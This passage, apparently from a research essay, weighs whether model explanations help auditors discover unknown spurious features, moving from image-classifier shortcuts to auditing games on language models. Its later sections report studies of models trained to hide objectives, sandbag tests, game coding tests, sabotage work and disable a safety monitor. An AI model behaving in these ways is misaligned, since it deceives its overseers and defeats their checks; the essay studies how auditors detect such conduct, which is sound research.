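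None of the three runs kept the gender hypothesis after the confirmation stage. In one run, edits that added or removed a man changed the model's output significantly, but an automatic audit judged that 11 of the 33 edits had also altered the hair colour or the person. The program dropped the hypothesis and kept two others, a beard and a sports stadium. The other two runs kept no hypotheses. Retraining on the edited pictures did not improve accuracy on the worst group, which was 42.8%, compared with 44.8% for the original model.

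The search also needs pictures that contradict the shortcut. In a collection of dog photographs, the images used to find mistakes came from the same locations as the training data, and the model made at most five errors per class. The method did not confirm any hypothesis that matched the list of locations Alavi had made beforehand.

### Confirmation needs its own controls

Alavi's results also show that an intervention can mislead. The method removes a suspected feature from the model's most confident pictures and adds it to the least confident ones. Almost any large edit will lower an extremely high score or raise an extremely low one, whether or not the feature matters. The original controls, a slight change in brightness and a blur, were too mild to reveal this. In the first round, the test rejected none of the 89 hypotheses it could check.

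Alavi later added a placebo, which replaces a feature with another of the same type, such as one forest background with another. The original test confirmed 14 of 64 placebos. When the real edits also had to beat a placebo, the test confirmed none of the 64, and all 34 distinct edits from the first round still passed. Alavi chose this control after seeing the results, so another team should check it on new data. The principle is sound, though, and DeGrave and colleagues applied it when they swapped random patches of X-rays as well as side markers.

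A test can also miss a real shortcut if it counts only changed predictions, as SPIRE does. Suppose the genuine feature adds 1 to a model's score for the correct class, and each of two shortcuts adds 0.8. A negative score means the wrong class:

- both shortcuts agree with the label: 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6
- one is reversed: 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.0
- both are reversed: 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6

If a model relies on two shortcuts and reversing either one alone never changes its prediction, a test that reverses them one at a time finds neither, although the model fails when both are reversed. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight planted shortcuts. A test that checked whether the prediction changed found none of them in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the score found all eight. For the knee model, the engineer should therefore record how much the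 score for grade 2 changes, even if the predicted grade stays the same.

Measuring the size of the change in score also worked for distributed signals, which heatmaps handle badly. In a related experiment with four shortcuts, two were a colour tint and a faint striped pattern over the picture. The method identified all four in every run, but Alavi had supplied the edits for each, so the experiment confirmed suspected shortcuts rather than discovering unknown ones.

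### Taking candidates from inside the model

A caption can mention only what the captioner noticed. Another approach takes its candidates from the model's own activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits these activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any given input:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ, with most of the zᵢ equal to zero

Here h is the list of activations in one layer, dᵢ is a fixed direction, and zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active. In TCAV, a user has to collect examples to get a direction, whereas an autoencoder learns thousands of directions without anyone naming a concept. People then look at the inputs that activate each feature most and try to work out what those inputs have in common.

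*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng et al., 2025) argues for the position in its title. This position makes sense because someone who already suspects the hospital tag can collect tagged X-rays and test for it directly, so an autoencoder adds little. An autoencoder is more useful when nobody has a suspicion, because it can still produce candidates.

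*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) compares tools for finding background features in a bird classifier that often misclassified waterbirds pictured on land. Switching off the background features found by a sparse autoencoder raised accuracy on these pictures from 48% to 53%. Accuracy reached 56% with a variant of the autoencoder and 71% with a cross-layer transcoder, the researchers' preferred tool. The transcoder also learns sparse features, but it tracks how those in one layer contribute to later layers. The comparison does not test whether these tools can discover unknown spurious features, because the researchers had sorted the training pictures by background and therefore knew what to remove.

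For discovery, Chen and colleagues use the transcoder to build a "concept circuit", a map of which features feed into which. They pick the feature that contributes most to a class, then look for earlier features that connect strongly to it but are rarely active in pictures of that class. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, this search found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which match earlier findings. The researchers do not report testing whether adding or removing graffiti changes the model's answer, and they planted no artifact for the search to find.

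Their criterion could also fail on the knee model. If nearly every grade 2 X-ray carries the hospital tag, the tag feature will often be active in that class, and the method would then label it "causal", meaning legitimate. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by combining pictures from three collections, but the engineer would need grade 2 X-rays from hospitals that don't use the tag.

Strong connections can also be accidental. Chen and colleagues found that unrelated features which rarely activate together can still have a large weight between them, which resembles the pattern their search treats as suspicious. To reduce this problem, they multiply each weight by how often the two features are active together. Switching off the ten most important concepts by this corrected measure lowered one model's accuracy from 60% to 22%, while using the raw weights lowered it only to 48%. The correction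 evidently helps, but it also shrinks the weights between features that are rarely active together, which are the ones the search is looking for.

With both tools, people still have to name the features. Chen and colleagues' transcoder has 6,144 features, so looking through them all at one minute each would take more than 100 hours. Ranking the features shortens the list, but a viewer might still see nothing unusual in the X-rays that activate a feature for exposure or scanner noise. A rare or faint cue may also never get its own feature, because an autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activations as a whole.

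### Known answers and distributed signals

The methods differ in how much their designers knew about the shortcuts before the search, and few of the tests included distributed signals:

| Method | Source of candidates | Shortcuts unknown to the designers | Distributed signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumb and colleagues (SPIRE) | Marked objects | Natural patterns in COCO | None |
| Păduraru and colleagues (BEE) | Phrases from captions | Several on ImageNet, such as firemen | None tested by intervention |
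| Ravuru and Srivastava (UNMASK) | Rules written as code | Mostly known, with some additions in online comments | Sentence length |
| Audio pipeline | Captions of sounds | None planted; "Beep" untested | Wind, named too loosely |
| Alavi | Captions and CLIP scores | None; standard benchmarks | Tint and faint stripes, with edits supplied |
| Chen and colleagues | Features inside the model | None; both examples match earlier work | None |

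Even when the designers knew the shortcut, they did not give it to the program. But they chose the prompts, filters and edits, and could have favoured the kind of feature they expected. For the bird and car pictures, Alavi supplied a set of exact edits, such as replacing the background, and a language model matched each hypothesis to one of them or to none. Alavi acknowledges that this tests selecting a known edit rather than discovering a new one. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier research had established which shortcuts each uses. That research may have been in the language model's training data, in which case the model could have proposed negation as a shortcut on MNLI partly from recall.

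Free descriptions are awkward to score even when the correct answer is known. Alavi chose the words that would count as correct before running the search. The method succeeded on two of five benchmarks under the strict rule and on four under a looser one, mostly because the strict rule rejected plurals, such as "watermarks" where the list had "watermark".

The firemen and tennis player examples are better evidence of discovery because nobody had planted those shortcuts, but we can't tell from them what share of the shortcuts SPIRE or BEE missed.

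Sentence length is the most encouraging result for finding distributed signals. It is a property of the whole input, it came from the generator rather than a supplied list, and both BERT and RoBERTa relied on it. UNMASK could find it because code can measure length as easily as it can search for a word. A candidate generator for images could likewise write measurements, such as mean brightness, sharpness or noise level, instead of taking phrases from captions, but none of the image methods here did this. For the model that responds only to brightness, mean brightness would then rank near the top. Such measurements would probably not be enough to find the cue that reveals a patient's race, which Gichoya and colleagues could not describe even after testing brightness, noise and fine detail.

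## Why audits depend on the discovery case

When a hospital audits a model to decide whether to deploy it, discovering unknown spurious features matters more than confirming suspected ones, because an auditor who can name a feature usually has a better way to check it than using a model explanation.

### What remains after direct tests

If the engineer suspects the hospital tag, she can paste it onto other X-rays. If she can't edit the images, she can compare the model's accuracy on tagged and untagged X-rays of the same grade. Either test measures how much the tag affects the model's results, which a heatmap can't do.

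The heatmap wouldn't save her much work either. To make it the way Adebayo and colleagues advise, she would need tagged images and the aligned class, which are most of what a direct test requires.

In a recent experiment, direct tests found nearly all the flaws planted in a set of clinical prediction models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict patients' outcomes. They then made 24 altered copies, each with one planted flaw: a group of patients whose risk it underestimated, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cut-off. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited all 32 models three times each, using only their predictions for patients it invented. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on altered copies.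 An ordinary script that searched for the same three kinds of flaw found all 24.

Neither auditor used heatmaps or looked inside the models. But the inputs were 25 named variables, such as age and blood pressure, which are much easier to change one at a time than features of an X-ray. The people who wrote the script also knew which three kinds of flaw to look for, and the language model's instructions listed the same three.

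Once an auditor has tested every feature she can think of, any remaining faults involve features she hasn't thought of. An explanation makes the audit safer only if it reveals some of those features.

### What a normal-looking explanation is worth

A hypothetical hospital group has 1,000 models, of which 120 rely on shortcuts from its checklist and 80 rely on shortcuts that nobody has listed. Direct tests catch all 120, but 80 of the 880 models that pass are still faulty. The odds that a passing model is faulty are therefore 80 to 800, or 0.1.

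A reviewer now looks at heatmaps for each of the 880 models. If a model's heatmaps look normal to her, Bayes' rule gives the new odds that it is faulty:

odds after = odds before × P(looks normal | faulty) / P(looks normal | clean)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that a normal-looking heatmap is no evidence at all, and a ratio near 0 means that it is strong evidence of safety. Suppose that 90% of clean models look normal:

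| Share of unlisted shortcuts the reviewer notices | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a normal-looking model is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 / 0.9 = 1.00 | 9.1% |
| 30% | 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78 | 7.2% |
| 90% | 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 | 1.1% |

If the reviewer flags only 10% of faulty models, the review doesn't lower the risk, because the reviewer flags clean models just as often. Even at 30%, the review lowers the risk only from 9.1% to 7.2%. The calculation doesn't include how well the method detects known features. A heatmap that highlights a suspected tag every time could still belong in the first row, since the direct tests have already removed the models that rely on that tag.

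When Adebayo and colleagues' cause-for-concern measure is very high, a reviewer who sees only X-rays without the tag would see much the same explanations whether or not the model relies on the tag, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

### Objections

This argument assumes that the auditor can test a named feature directly, which is not always possible. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of direct tests on language models by editing prompts and comparing the answers. In one example, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A full investigation of such a behaviour cost one to two dollars. But about a tenth of the effects did not recur when a program carried out the same edit again, and about a tenth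 of the edits changed more than one thing.

Some causes have no clean edit. For example, a model may behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested, without mentioning this in its answer. An explanation may then be the best evidence available, but no direct test can show whether it is right. As Karvonen and colleagues argue, researchers first need to try explanation tools on questions with known answers.

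The researchers asked a language model to predict whether an edit would change another model's behaviour, with or without tools that read the other model's activations. None of the three tools improved the predictions. In a series of checks on Gemma, the tools changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never mentioned that one caused the other. These results are a good reason not to rely on the tools when there is no other way to check their output.

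Confirmation can also guide a repair, as it did with Kauffmann and colleagues' truck classifier. Plumb and colleagues used confirmed patterns to create extra training data that made a model rely less on those patterns. These uses are good reasons to explain a model that is known to be faulty, but they don't help an auditor who has no grounds to suspect a fault. A repaired model still has to be tested directly.

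A third objection is that many real failures recur, so a good checklist may catch most of them. This is probably true in fields where the same scanners, markers and chest drains repeatedly cause failures. Liu and Yang's script was in effect a checklist, and it caught one flaw that the language model missed. Hospitals should therefore start with a checklist. But they can check each entry with direct tests, which don't need model explanations, and someone had to discover each problem before it could be listed.

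The last objection, which is harder to answer, is that an explanation doesn't have to prove anything if it turns a vague worry into a testable suspicion. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post by Bricken, Wang and colleagues, describes an automated investigator that did this. It used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by checking the model's behaviour.

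Karvonen and colleagues doubt that tools are often needed for this step. They took four published cases in which a tool had suggested why a model was behaving oddly, and gave two older language models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. But this applies only once someone has noticed odd behaviour, and the engineer with the knee model hasn't, because its grades look right.

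### Auditing games

Auditing games test discovery, the harder case. One team plants a fault in a model, and others search for it without being told what it is. Most recent games use language models, and the planted fault is a hidden behaviour or goal rather than a spurious feature, but the auditors still have to think of the fault themselves.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known game, in which researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective, so blinded discovery is possible. But a game with four teams can't show how much each tool contributed, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

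Auditors did worse in another 2025 game, in which they had to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests (sandbagging). None of the ten detection methods, which included questioning the models, examining their activations and retraining them, reliably identified these models.

### Success rates by tool

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language model as the auditor, so they could repeat the same search with different tools. Each model it investigated was a version of Meta's Llama with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses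 described the behaviour.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The other tools are either black-box or white-box. Black-box tools change how the auditor questions the model. Prefilling makes the model begin its answer with chosen words, user sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of a reply, and text completion makes it continue plain text outside a chat. White-box tools, which include sparse autoencoders, read or change the model's activations.

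| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second language model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a second language model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second language model | 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
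| Activations shifted towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The biggest gains came from asking more varied questions. The same three black-box tools did not help when used by hand, partly because the auditor neglected them. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

The effect of the white-box tools depended on how the models had been trained. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. On models that had the same weaker training but had learned from example conversations, the rate changed by less than a point. When the training against confessing was stronger, the tools lowered the success rate for both types of model, by 3.5 and 3.8 points. Averaged over all four kinds of training, the effect was close to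 zero.

Tools did help in some cases, despite this average. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, the auditor identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed activity related to regulation, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy. This is discovery in the full sense, because the auditor would rarely have asked that question without the tool. But the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with automated prefilling and in 15 of 16 with text completion, neither of which uses the model's activations.

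In other cases, the tool produced a good clue but the auditor couldn't interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis (confirmation) is easier than coming up with one (discovery).

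None of the tools let the auditor search the training data, so the benchmark can't show how much such a search would add. User sampling, in which the auditor has the model write the user's side of the conversation, is a partial substitute. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and user sampling made these models produce users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confessing, while no white-box tool helped.

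### Training a model to report on itself

Another approach has since matched the best of these results. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own planted behaviours. They trained it on many copies of a model whose planted behaviours were known, then attached it to models with behaviours it had not been trained on. On AuditBench, an auditor with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, which is almost as high as the add-on's result.

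The add-on was also tested on a replica of the model with the hidden reward objective. It described 16 of the model's 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 without the add-on, but never the objective behind them. An auditor given this list of odd behaviours would still have had to work out what they had in common.

For the sandbagging models, 33.0% of the add-on's answers contained a claim of some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. The likelihood ratio is 33.0 / 15.8, or about 2.1, so one such claim roughly doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging. That is useful for deciding which models to examine further, but it is far too weak to establish that a particular model is sandbagging.

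### An audit with clean models

AuditBench has no clean models, so it can't be used to measure how often an auditor suspects a model that has no planted fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind exercise at Anthropic that included clean models. The team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign versions. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to classify the five models.

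He got all five right, which coin tosses would do about 3% of the time. He was more than 97% sure about the saboteurs and gave each benign model less than a 50% chance of being one. The clues came from what the models did in the conversations, such as disabling a safety monitor they had been asked to fix.

Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost in the averages because all five models also misbehaved in more ordinary ways. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Averaging heatmaps over thousands of X-rays could hide a rare hospital tag in the same way.

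The exercise was easier than a real audit because the researcher knew he was looking for sabotage, and the saboteurs made little effort to hide it. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that subtler or better-concealed sabotage would be a harder test.

### What a sound test of explanations needs

Researchers could borrow from these games to test whether explanations help people discover spurious features. Participants would have to be blinded to both the fault and its kind. Liu and Yang note that their study does not show what a language model would find if it had not been told the kinds of flaw. For the knee model, even a hint to look for "marks in the image" would rule out most of the alternatives.

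Participants also need to see clean models, and to know that some models may be clean. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that an automated auditor often described a hidden quirk in an ordinary Llama model that had none. The auditor correctly concluded that there was no quirk only 8% of the time when the model had simply been asked about itself, and about half the time with two other prompts. It typically reported that the model was trying to maximise user engagement, which is vague enough to fit almost any chatbot. In Liu and Yang's study, 21 of 24 audits of clean models listed at least one problem, so a reported problem was almost no evidence of a planted flaw.

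Researchers who plant a fault in a model must check that the model actually shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a preregistered test to 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller language model than Llama. A model passed if it showed its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the planted behaviour is weak or absent.

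How a model learned a fault also affects how well interpretability tools can find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models that showed the same planted behaviour about equally often but had learned it in different ways, and found that the tools did much better on some than on others. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that brief extra training on one behaviour leaves unusual traces in a model's activations that these tools can detect, while behaviours that arise naturally don't leave these traces. A fair test would therefore include shortcuts that models learned during their main training, such as the planted tags in the 2022 study.

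The faults should include distributed signals, since a test with only tags and stripes would probably overstate how well heatmaps work. The auditing games offer little guidance on such signals, because AuditBench's behaviours can all be described in a sentence and every input in the stroke models has a name. For X-rays, researchers could plant blur, noise or a change in contrast, and report the results separately from those for visible artifacts.

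One group needs to work without explanations but with the same images, predictions and time, and the same freedom to edit images and rerun the model. In AuditBench, 8 of 16 runs with the sparse autoencoder succeeded, which would look like strong evidence for interpretability if there were no such group to compare with. The tool helped, since those runs succeeded more often than runs with chat alone, but automated questioning was better at finding that behaviour.

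Participants should get credit only for naming the feature, not for giving a low rating or remarking that something about the background looks odd. The researchers should decide in advance which descriptions count, so that "out of focus" is accepted as well as "blurred". They should also limit the number of guesses. If there are 50 plausible features and each person may name ten, someone who picks at random has a 20% chance of naming the right one. When a participant names a feature the researchers did not plant, the researchers should test it directly, because the model may have learned a shortcut they didn't know about.

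Such an experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose 10% of people find the feature without explanations and 30% find it with them. The experiment would need about 62 people in each group, each judging one faulty model, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need many different faulty models. Liu and Yang audited each of 24 models three times, but the three audits of a model always agreed on whether the planted flaw was there, so they counted the 72 audits as only 24 independent results.
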